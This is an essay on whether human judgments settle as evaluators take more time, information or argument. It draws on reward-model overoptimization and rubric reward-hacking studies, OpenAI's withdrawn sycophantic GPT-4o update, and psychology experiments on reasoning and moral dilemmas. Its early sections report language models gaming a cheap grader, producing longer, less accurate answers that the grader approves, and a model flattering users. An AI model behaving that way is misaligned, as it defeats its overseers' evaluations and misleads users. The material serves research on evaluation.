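# Whether human evaluation converges as care, time and deliberation increase

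## What would it mean for evaluation to converge?

Evaluation converges if judgments about a thing eventually stop changing as the people judging it take more care. A teacher who rereads an essay may raise the mark, and a committee that hears another witness may reverse its decision. Such changes might eventually stop, but they might also continue for as long as anyone keeps looking, or the outcome might depend on who spoke last. An evaluator here is any person, group or procedure that gives a verdict, which can be a choice, a score or a probability.

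The question relates to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what its designers wanted it to measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. For example, a call centre that wants helpful staff might pay them a bonus based on how many calls they finish in an hour. Before the bonus, the quick agents may well have been the ones who knew the answers. Once it is introduced, agents learn to get rid of callers with hard questions, so they finish more calls but give worse help.

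Somebody has to judge the help before we can say that it got worse. A manager might listen to the recordings and reject calls that were counted as successes. More generally, a proxy could be said to fail when a stronger evaluator, one with more time, information, skill or argument, rejects what a weaker one approved. AI researchers have turned this definition into an experimental method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" scoring model in place of human judges, because human judgments cost too much to collect in bulk. They trained a proxy to imitate the gold model, optimized against the proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

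*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with two AI judges. A cheap judge scored a language model's answers to medical questions against a written list of criteria, and the model learned from those scores. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's kept climbing to 72%. The paper also tracked an "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the cheap judge marks as satisfied and the stronger judge rejects, which expresses the definition above as a number.

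Yang and colleagues don't treat the stronger judge as ground truth, so they draw conclusions only from the fact that the two score curves diverge, not from the size of the gap. A judge who is always too harsh by the same amount would lower the whole curve but could not make it turn down while the other rises. This is a good argument against a fixed bias, but, as they point out, it does not exclude a judge whose errors change as the model's answers change. To check for that, they had to look at which criteria the weaker judge was overcrediting and how the answers had changed.

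A further evaluator can overturn the verdict again. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a good judge, one that agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 92% of criteria. The training judge approved of the trained model's answers, and so did the panel when it applied the list of criteria, preferring them to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the list, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Physicians with an afternoon for each answer might agree with the panel's second verdict, or they might find that the longer answers contained a warning the patient needed. The definition of proxy failure gives no reason to treat the panel's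 verdict as final.

Some proposals define the target as the judgment people would reach at the end of reflection, rather than at any particular stage. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* proposes an AI system that picks the action its operator would consider good "upon reflection", and adds that this phrase itself needs a formal definition. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the target as the answer people would give if their biases were pointed out and they had all the world's knowledge and as much time to think as they liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. These definitions work only if reflection has an end. The same paper says it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans, and that people and cultures would probably still disagree after reaching it.

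### The evaluation sequence

Let x be the thing being judged, such as an answer, a policy or a moral case. Let V₁(x) be the verdict of a quick evaluator, V₂(x) the verdict of a more careful one, and so on. The list V₁(x), V₂(x), V₃(x), … is an evaluation sequence. A reversal is a change of verdict from one step to the next.

The sequence of verdicts converges if, after some step, the verdict never changes. An editor who accepts a paper, rejects it on a second reading and rejects it on every later reading has converged, despite the one reversal. Scores and probabilities need only approach some value L, meaning that for any positive margin, all verdicts from some step onward lie within that margin of L.

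In oscillation, the verdict always reverses again, however far along the sequence one goes. The reversals need not be regular, and they may become very rare.

A verdict drifts when it keeps changing because of features of the process, such as who speaks and in what order, rather than because of the case x. A committee that sides with whoever spoke last drifts, though an outsider who saw only its votes might mistake this for oscillation. To tell the two apart, one has to change the order of speakers while keeping the case the same, and see whether the verdict changes with the order.

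Defining path dependence requires at least two sequences. One careful process might settle on the verdict L while another, applied to the same x, settles on a different verdict M, even though each looks stable on its own. For example, a jury that always hears the prosecution first might settle on guilt in a case where a jury that always hears the defence first settles on acquittal.

### More care of what kind?

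The numbering assumes that somebody can rank evaluators by care, which is questionable because more time, more information and more argument do different things. More time lets a person work further on what they already have, which helps when the difficulty is computational, as in chess or the design of a transit system. More information supplies missing facts. To decide whether an injury amounts to malpractice, an evaluator needs to know some medicine and some law, and studying the file for longer won't provide them. More argument presents the evaluator with considerations that someone else has selected, perhaps in order to win.

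*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a person choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali. The person leans towards Bali, decides against it on hearing that their passport will not arrive in time, then returns to it on hearing that an expedited service needs only two weeks. Each argument added a relevant fact, but the person's verdict depended on where the exchange stopped.

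An evaluator with a week and no library can't be ranked as stronger or weaker than one with ten minutes and a library. An experimenter therefore has to say which kind of care is increasing and hold the others fixed, or admit that several are changing at once. Outside experiments, people may not know which evaluation is stronger when they most need to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users' judgement, watched the model in general use for two days, and then withdrew the update.

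In hindsight, the expert testers were the stronger evaluator. This was less clear beforehand, when they had long experience and an uneasy feeling, while the trial had real users and numbers. But the update had been trained using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the company's trials look at similar ratings. A trial that relies on the kind of ratings the model was trained to earn adds less care than its size suggests.

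### A hundred answers, judged four times

Suppose a group of evaluators approves or rejects each of 100 answers after one minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day. After one minute, they approve 60. In the first version of this example, they reverse fewer of their judgments as they take more time.

| Step | Approved → rejected | Rejected → approved | Reversals | Approved after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
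| 1 minute to 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 5 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 2 | 2 | 4 | 59 |

In the second version they do not.

| Step | Approved → rejected | Rejected → approved | Reversals | Approved after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to 10 minutes | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 10 | 9 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 10 | 10 | 20 | 59 |

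The reversal rate is the share of items whose verdict changes at a given step. It falls from 20% to 9% to 4% in the settling version and stays near 20% in the churning one. Yet the approval rates in the last column are the same in both (60, 60, 59, 59), so anyone who saw only those would conclude in both cases that an hour's thought makes almost no difference. The approval rate changes only when more verdicts switch in one direction than in the other. Survey researchers have the same problem with opinion polls, where they have to interview the same people twice to find out how many changed their minds while the total stayed steady.

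Even the reversal rate doesn't show how reversals are spread across answers. The 59 reversals in the churning version could all fall on the same 21 answers, which swing back and forth while the other 79 never change. Or each could fall on a different answer, so that only 41 of the 100 keep their original verdict throughout. In the first case, the remedy might be to set aside a small class of hard questions. In the second, almost any verdict is suspect. Telling the two cases apart requires a record of every verdict each answer received.

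### Noise, accuracy and rival processes

Some of those 20 reversals might have nothing to do with care, because people give different answers to the same question on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of presentation. On uncontroversial pairs in the larger study, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they made a different choice roughly 10–18% of the time across the two studies.

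Random variation alone can produce the churning table. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, then the chance that two of their answers differ is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. If such a person reversed 20% of their answers after an extra hour, that would not show that the hour had any effect. The experiment needs a baseline in which evaluators judge again with no extra care. A person's most frequent answer over many repetitions can also be quite stable even when their individual answers vary, so pure noise is less worrying than it looks.

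Systematic change is different, because the later verdicts come from a changed way of judging. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger kidney study, which analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time on average. The study also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the weight they gave to factors such as dependents or years of life gained had shifted.

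Keswani and colleagues' evidence against pure noise is mixed. Participants changed their answers more often on cases that were close according to their own fitted models, but people with fixed values and wandering attention would do the same. The stronger evidence is that models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Day-to-day noise would not produce this pattern, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants also came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which from choices recorded without reasons.

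Even once the noise is gone and the verdicts have settled, they may be wrong. Agreement between verdicts doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reversal can introduce a mistake as well as correct one. If 15 of the first 20 reversals in the settling table correct a mistake and 5 introduce one, ten more verdicts are right than before. If 5 correct a mistake and 15 introduce one, ten fewer are right. The table would look the same in both cases, and the experimenter could distinguish them only with an independent answer key.

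Often there is no answer key, so researchers measure agreement with a better judge instead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another. That is reassuring, but it is still only agreement, and they do not rule out errors that all their AI judges share, which one of their own results gives some reason to suspect. Judged against the panel, the weak training judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, yet the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A typical mistake was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. If judges of different strength tend to err in the same ways, their agreement is weaker evidence of truth than the number of judges would suggest.

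Judgments that settle under one process may settle on a different verdict under another. The panel of three AI models favoured the trained model when it had a list of criteria and the original model when it didn't, though its members were the same both times. Neither result tracks judgments over a sequence of steps, so this isn't path dependence in the strict sense. But it shows that two careful procedures can produce large majorities for opposite verdicts. To claim that evaluation leads to a single verdict, a researcher has to run at least two processes until each settles and compare the results.

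### What a finite experiment can show

Every experiment stops after some number of steps, but convergence is a claim about all the steps that follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a similar problem with two hypotheses, that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. Any finite collection of swans is consistent with both, since the swans that don't fit may be the exceptions. Likewise, any finite record of verdicts is consistent with the reversals eventually ending or continuing forever.

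The swan problem still has a partial solution. If one of the two hypotheses is true, an observer who switches views whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour will eventually hold the right view and keep it, though without knowing when that has happened. Likewise, someone who could assume that a sequence of approvals and rejections converges could adopt the latest verdict each time and would end up with the final one.

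Whether evaluation converges is a harder question. No method can reach the right answer for every possible sequence of verdicts, even given unlimited time. Suppose a method predicts after each verdict whether the verdicts will settle, and an opponent chooses the verdicts. The opponent keeps the verdict fixed until the method predicts "settles", then reverses it at every step until the method predicts "never settles", and then repeats the cycle. If the prediction eventually stops changing, the opponent stays in the current phase forever and the prediction is wrong. If the prediction keeps changing, the verdicts never settle and the method never reaches a final answer. Any argument from data to convergence therefore needs an assumption about how verdicts change. Falling reversal rates are not enough without one, since rarer reversals imply a last one only under certain mathematical conditions.

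Claims about convergence are easier to test experimentally when they include numbers. A single reversal after the first hour refutes the claim that no verdict changes after an hour. The claim that fewer than 5% of verdicts change between an hour and a day can be tested with ordinary statistics, but this takes a larger sample than one might expect. Even if none of 100 independent verdicts is reversed, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

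## Does a person's verdict settle with more time to think?

The simplest way to make an evaluation more careful is to give the evaluator more time, which can make a very large difference on questions about a long text. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write four-option multiple-choice questions about them. Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text and answered with no time limit, taking about an hour over 20 questions. The timed readers chose the right answer 48.2% of the time and the untimed readers 91.2%.

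The researchers labelled a question "hard" if most of the readers who had a time limit got it wrong. These questions, called QuALITY-HARD, make up 3,360 of the 6,737 in the dataset. AI researchers have since used such questions to test whether debate helps a judge. When new readers answered a sample of the questions without a time limit, their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard ones and 97.0% of the others.

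The hard subset shows that time can reverse a verdict, but not how often this happens, because Pang and colleagues chose only questions on which the quick verdict was wrong and the slow one was right. Some questions also ended up in the subset by chance. Even if all the questions had been equally difficult, and each timed reader had a 48% chance of answering correctly, most of the five readers would have been wrong on about 54% of the questions.

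Pang and colleagues also dropped 883 of 7,620 questions, either because the slow readers and the writer produced no majority answer or because most slow readers found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. For the remaining questions, the majority's answer counts as correct. The high untimed score therefore comes partly from how they chose the questions, and it measures agreement among careful readers rather than agreement with an independent answer key.

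The timed and untimed readers of each question were different people, so nobody reversed their own answer. If one group had answered both ways with the same results, its share of right answers would have risen by 43 percentage points. Only 8.8% of the untimed answers were wrong, so at most 8.8% could have changed from right to wrong. To produce the 43-point rise, between 43% and 51.8% would have had to change from wrong to right.

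Much of that gain probably comes from reading more of the story rather than thinking longer, since a person with 40 seconds hasn't read most of it. Skill matters too. The timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of the project to 58.4% in the last, with no more time per question, probably because they had found better ways to search.

### Two answers from the same person

Two-response experiments hold the information fixed. A person gives the first answer that comes to mind, then sees the same problem again and thinks for as long as they like before giving a final answer. In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) ran four such experiments, with tight deadlines and a distracting task to stop people from reasoning their way to the first answer. In *Adieu Bias*, a later study that used the method with French speakers, for example, participants had to memorise a pattern of four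 dots in a 3 × 3 grid, then had three seconds to answer a problem while keeping the pattern in mind.

In the best-known problem in this research, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out what the ball costs. The right answer is 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The usual explanation is that the wrong answer comes to mind quickly and people who get the problem right have stopped to correct it.

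Bago and De Neys found that this account overstates the role of reflection. Right final answers followed a right first answer more often than a wrong one. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) found the same pattern in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, where many people who were right after thinking had been right before they had time to think.

That comparison leaves out anyone who started with the right answer and abandoned it. If 30 out of 100 people are right both times, 10 correct a mistake and 10 replace a right answer with a wrong one, three-quarters of the right final answers were right from the start. But 40 people were right before the extra time and 40 are right after it, so it has done no net good. Careful thought can go wrong when people apply a rule that doesn't fit. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* used problems in which people judge which of two groups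 a person belongs to, given the sizes of the groups and a description of the person. On standard problems, participants chose the larger group 79% of the time. On altered problems, where that rule was inappropriate, they still chose it 65% of the time.

When extra time helps on such problems, it mainly lets people catch errors. People can add 10 cents to $1.10 and see that the total is wrong without any new information, but they need a reason to check. The Psychologist reports that in the 2017 experiments, people who were less confident in their first answer tended to spend longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. *Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) cites a decade of studies suggesting that people who give the tempting wrong answer can often sense that something is wrong. Such doubt would lead people to spend more time on the answers that need it, though someone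 who is confident in a wrong answer gets no such warning.

Someone who has already given an answer may instead use the extra time to find support for it. This is hard to detect from two answers, because a person who says "10 cents" twice may have built a case for it or may not have checked it. An experimenter could compare these people with others who had the same time to think but never committed to a first answer. If the second group did better, early commitment would explain the difference. Some two-response experiments make commitment especially likely. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, participants saw their first answer on the second screen and were asked to revise or confirm it.

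The same study asked people to give their first response within five seconds, but the median response took nine, and the compliance rate was only 23.6% in the standard version. If people had already reflected before their first answer, the experiment would miss some of the reversals that reflection caused. Bago and De Neys's tighter deadlines and memory task reduce this problem, but they also make it more likely that a wrong first answer comes from misreading the question.

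### Changing an answer in an exam

Students taking an exam have a strong reason to get the answers right and can choose which ones to reconsider. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, examined the eraser marks on 1,561 students' multiple-choice tests. According to *Why we should second guess ourselves* (2012), a blog post on the study, 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

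These figures are better than guesswork would produce. On a test with four options, a student who guesses at random and then switches at random goes from wrong to right 25% of the time, from right to wrong 25% of the time, and from wrong to wrong 50% of the time, so the expected score stays the same. The students' changes helped twice as often as they hurt, and this seems to be typical. In an article for NYU Stern, the researchers say that none of 33 earlier studies found that people lowered their scores by changing answers.

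The percentages are shares of the changes, not of all answers, so they don't show how often students changed their answers. A student who changes four answers on a 100-question test can expect to gain about one mark. Because students chose which answers to change, the result doesn't show that they would gain by reconsidering all of them. About three-quarters of the answers they changed had been wrong, which suggests they were good at picking out their weak answers.

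A later exam study, which one of its researchers describes in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, supports this reading. Students marked each original answer as a "guess" or "known" and noted whether they had revised it. Most revisions led to a right answer. On the questions students were least sure about, their first answer was wrong more than half the time.

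Many people still believe they should stick with their first instinct. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller explain this partly by regret, since people blame themselves more for abandoning a right answer than for failing to correct a wrong one. If this explanation is right, a person may keep a verdict because they are afraid to change it, and an observer could mistake this reluctance for convergence.

### Averaging two guesses

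A second numerical estimate can be useful even if it is worse than the first. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate on average, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. With an immediate second guess, the gain was about a tenth of what people would have got by averaging their first guess with a stranger's. After three weeks, it was about a third.

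To see why this works, suppose that each guess equals the truth plus a bias b, which is the same every time, and noise, which varies between guesses with mean zero and variance s². The expected squared error of one guess is b² + s². If the noise in each guess is independent, the average of n guesses has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. With a bias of 6 percentage points and noise with a standard deviation of 8, the expected squared error is 100 for one guess and 68 for the average of two. It stays above 36 however many guesses the person makes.

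The average of one person's guesses therefore converges on the truth plus that person's bias. Another person's guess helps more because they will usually have a different bias, which may partly cancel the first. An immediate second guess helps less than one made three weeks later because people still remember their first guess, so the two share much of their noise.

Averaging a person's repeated answers would do little for the bat-and-ball problem. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* uses the problem to illustrate systematic rather than random error, since 10 cents is the most common answer. If a person says 10 cents every time, the average will be 10 cents too, so they have to notice the mistake and replace the answer. For the question about airports, where most people have no calculation to check, averaging both answers works better than trusting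 the later one.

### When giving reasons makes a preference worse

In matters of taste, spending time explaining their preferences may make people's judgments worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students compared brands of strawberry jam. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The rankings of students who analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other students, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, which in this case meant course evaluations by other students.

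Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, explain this by the kind of reason that comes to mind. A person might like a Monet painting without knowing why. When they try to explain the feeling, the easiest reasons to put into words may be that some colours are unpleasant and a haystack is a dull subject. They then adopt the less favourable opinion these reasons support. In rationalisation, by contrast, people look for reasons to keep the opinion they have. Wilson and colleagues accept that people also do this, and expect reasons to change an opinion mainly when the person knows little about the subject or has mixed feelings about it. In an earlier study by Wilson's group, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not.

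The jam experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. As the MIT Press Reader points out, most participants tasted all five jams before writing about any of them, so they may have relied on memory. In an early version, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion. Participants may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they wrote. The explanation for the result assumes that people have poor access to the causes of their preferences, which psychologists dispute. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* notes that people's confidence in their choices often rises with the quality of those choices.

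There is little replication evidence. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* register, which pairs findings from that journal with later attempts to repeat them, has no entry for the jam study, so it records neither a successful nor a failed replication. A related finding, that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it, has had a much larger test. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated that experiment in many laboratories. Describing the face lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points when people did it just before the test, but by only about 4 when they did it some 20 minutes earlier. This supports the idea that putting an impression into words can interfere with it, at least for a while.

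A bolder claim, that people choose better when they are distracted from thinking at all, has replicated poorly. In one early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four fictional cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers could not reproduce the effect. It also describes a later experiment with almost 400 people, in which about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, answered at once or did a puzzle first. If the harm in the jam study is real, it seems to come from having to state reasons rather than from thinking for longer.

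### After the second answer

Hardly any of these studies collect a third verdict on the same thing. Two-response experiments are designed to collect only two. Eraser marks show which options a student gave up, but not whether they went back and forth. In the kidney studies, people judged the same moral case many times, but each judgment wasn't made more careful than the last. The extra time is also often very short. In the first experiment of *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, people who planned to deliberate took 9.5 seconds on average, about four seconds longer than people who planned to answer spontaneously.

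The longest series comes from *Do we debias ourselves?*, in which participants solved 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem with different contents, along with control problems, in a one-hour session. *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019) reports similar experiments, some with feedback on whether answers were right. Most participants stayed biased. A minority learned to avoid the mistake, and then seemed to get the answer right intuitively, without needing the extra time. Participants were practising one type of problem rather than returning to a single question with more care. Even so, many gave answer after answer without discovering a mistake that one addition would expose.

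Wilson and colleagues' 1993 study comes closest to following a single judgment over time. They showed 43 women five posters, two of famous paintings and three humorous ones, and asked about half the women to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. All the women then rated the posters and chose one to take home. Twenty of the 21 women who had not given reasons chose a painting, compared with only 14 of the 22 who had. At that point both groups liked their chosen posters about equally, but when the researchers telephoned an average of 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with theirs.

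Wilson and colleagues conclude that giving reasons changed the women's preferences only temporarily, and that their original feelings then returned. But nobody rated the posters before writing down reasons, so the original feelings are inferred from the other group. The women who gave reasons and still chose a painting were also less satisfied than the women who chose one without giving reasons, which is odd if the dissatisfaction came from choosing the wrong kind of poster. The groups were small, so this difference could be chance. Having each woman rate all five posters before giving reasons, straight afterwards and a month later would show whether her opinion had returned to where it started.

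## Do moral and philosophical judgments hold up under reflection?

Researchers can't score answers to moral dilemmas as correct or incorrect, but they can measure how often people change their answers and what makes them do it. For example, a person might say on Monday that it is right to kill one stranger to save five, and on Tuesday that it is wrong. The person's judgment is drifting if it depends on what they happened to read just beforehand.

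Most of the experiments use versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept flipping the switch and reject pushing the man. The traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The heavy man's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to help them.

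### Philosophers and the order of cases

People judge Switch (diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) more harshly when they have just judged Push (pushing one person in front of the trolley to save five). *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found this order effect in other academics, in people outside universities, and in professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist it because they know these cases well. Among the philosophers, 54% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for the other academics, and 53% and 68% for the non-academics. The effect was no smaller among the 91 philosophers who had a doctorate and a background in ethics, at 50% and 75%.

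A larger experiment was a stronger test of whether expertise and reflection remove the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases, Switch and either Push or Drop, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Half the participants were assigned to a reflection condition, which told them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine variants of the case and other ways of describing it. They then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The median time on the first case was 98 seconds in the reflection condition and 49 seconds for the other participants.

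Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift of 0.62 standard deviations from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2 (0.18 standard deviations) and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3 (0.31). Participants gave Switch and Push identical ratings 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that the order effect was smaller among philosophers, people told to reflect, or philosophers told to reflect, although the sample was large enough that even a small difference would probably have shown up. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave identical ratings in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. That contrast could be due to chance, because there were only 99 specialists and many such comparisons.

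People told to reflect judged Push and Drop more harshly, and gave identical ratings to their two cases 39% of the time, compared with 54% for everyone else. But their verdicts depended on the order of the cases just as much as everyone else's did, so the change doesn't by itself show that more thought brought them closer to their considered view.

Believing that one's view is settled doesn't seem to reduce the order effect either. Forty percent of the philosophers said they had a stable opinion on the trolley problem and the doctrine of the double effect before the experiment, and the effect was no smaller for them. Some of them may have had a stable opinion about what is permissible but been unsure whether to rate an action 3 or 4.

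### The same choice in different words

The participants also read differently worded versions of the same choice. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read about the same programs described by how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they first read the version about deaths, compared with 32% when they first read the version about people saved. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 47% would therefore have chosen differently had they read the other version first. The effect was no smaller with reflection or among philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects.

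The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such choices may be rational, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then also follow the wording in the next scenario, but those who had already seen a similar scenario with the opposite wording split more evenly. They add that experts would presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact.

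Another defence, harder to dismiss, is that some philosophers may have thought the programs equally good, since a one-in-four chance of saving 800 people saves 200 on average, the same as Program A. They still had to choose one, and could let the wording break the tie without making a moral mistake. Adding an "equally good" option would show how much of the 47% consists of ties.

### Principles that follow the cases

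Unstable verdicts on cases may also make people's general principles unstable. At the end of the 2012 experiment, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of the double effect. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The order of another pair of cases, about moral luck, seemed to add to the effect. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference between the cases, 70% accepted the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order.

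Schwitzgebel thinks many philosophers reached their verdicts for reasons they weren't aware of and then chose a principle to justify them. In a comment on the post, Jeremy Pierce objects that finding the principle behind one's judgments about cases is a proper method in ethics. That may be so, but if the verdicts depend on the order in which the cases are presented, a principle fitted to them will too.

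The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this result. Philosophers accepted the doctrine 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% of the time when it came second. But the procedure had changed, and only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few to rule out an effect as large as the first one. The evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes which principles philosophers accept.

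### The same dilemma a week later

Order experiments compare different people, so they don't show how often one person's verdict changes. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2016) asked people to judge five dilemmas and then judge them again at least eight days later. The correlation between each person's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so the correlation doesn't show what share of verdicts changed.

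In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save others in six dilemmas. They asked again 6–8 days later, and 241 of the participants answered a third time after another 6–8 days. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and the researchers counted a reversal when an answer crossed the midpoint.

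| Dilemma | Way of saving the others | Reversals, first to second session | Reversals, second to third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Kill a patient for their organs | 8% | 6% |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railroad car | 10% | 7% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to avoid discovery | 12% | 10% |
| Expedition | Kill one hostage so that others can escape | 16% | 15% |
| Shark | Lure a shark towards one swimmer | 16% | 17% |
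| Gas | Divert poison gas towards one worker | 20% | 16% |
| All six | | 14% | 12% |

Another 11% of verdicts moved onto or off the midpoint between the first two sessions, so about a quarter changed in kind. Gas closely resembles Switch, and Footbridge is the same case as Push, so the verdicts that changed more from week to week also depended more on the order of the cases.

The reversals were spread across many people. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, about 40% of people would reverse none of the six (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40), and 46% actually reversed none. The fall from 14% to 12% is only weak evidence that verdicts were settling, partly because the people who dropped out or failed an attention check before the third session may have been less careful than those who remained.

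Reflection between sessions could have caused some of the reversals, which would make them less worrying. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this and found few. A change made for a good reason should usually last, but people who had already reversed on a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing between the second and third sessions, which returned them to their original side. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they made about 19% of all reversals. People don't always know why they change their minds, so these results don't rule out reflection, but they give little reason to think it was the main cause.

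An immediate second look may miss this kind of instability. In the larger of the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice before continuing. They went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials for any repeated case, but their answers to controversial cases varied much more across sessions. A stable verdict may also reflect less thought, as when someone considers only the number of dependents. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose choices relied on fewer features of the patients gave more consistent answers, even after allowing for how difficult each case was for them.

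All these dilemmas are hypothetical, and people might answer more consistently if their choices had real consequences. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) introduced a trolley task in which choices affect other participants' payments, and tested it on people who also judged hypothetical versions. Repeating such a task after a week would show whether real stakes make judgments more stable.

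### Can reflection or argument move a moral verdict?

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tried to make people reflect before they judged. In their first experiment, some participants solved three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem, before judging dilemmas in which killing one person would save others. The rest solved the puzzles afterwards. People who did the puzzles first found the killing more acceptable, averaging 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the others. This fitted the theory that quick emotional reactions lead people to condemn such killings and that reflection makes people more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by its overall consequences.

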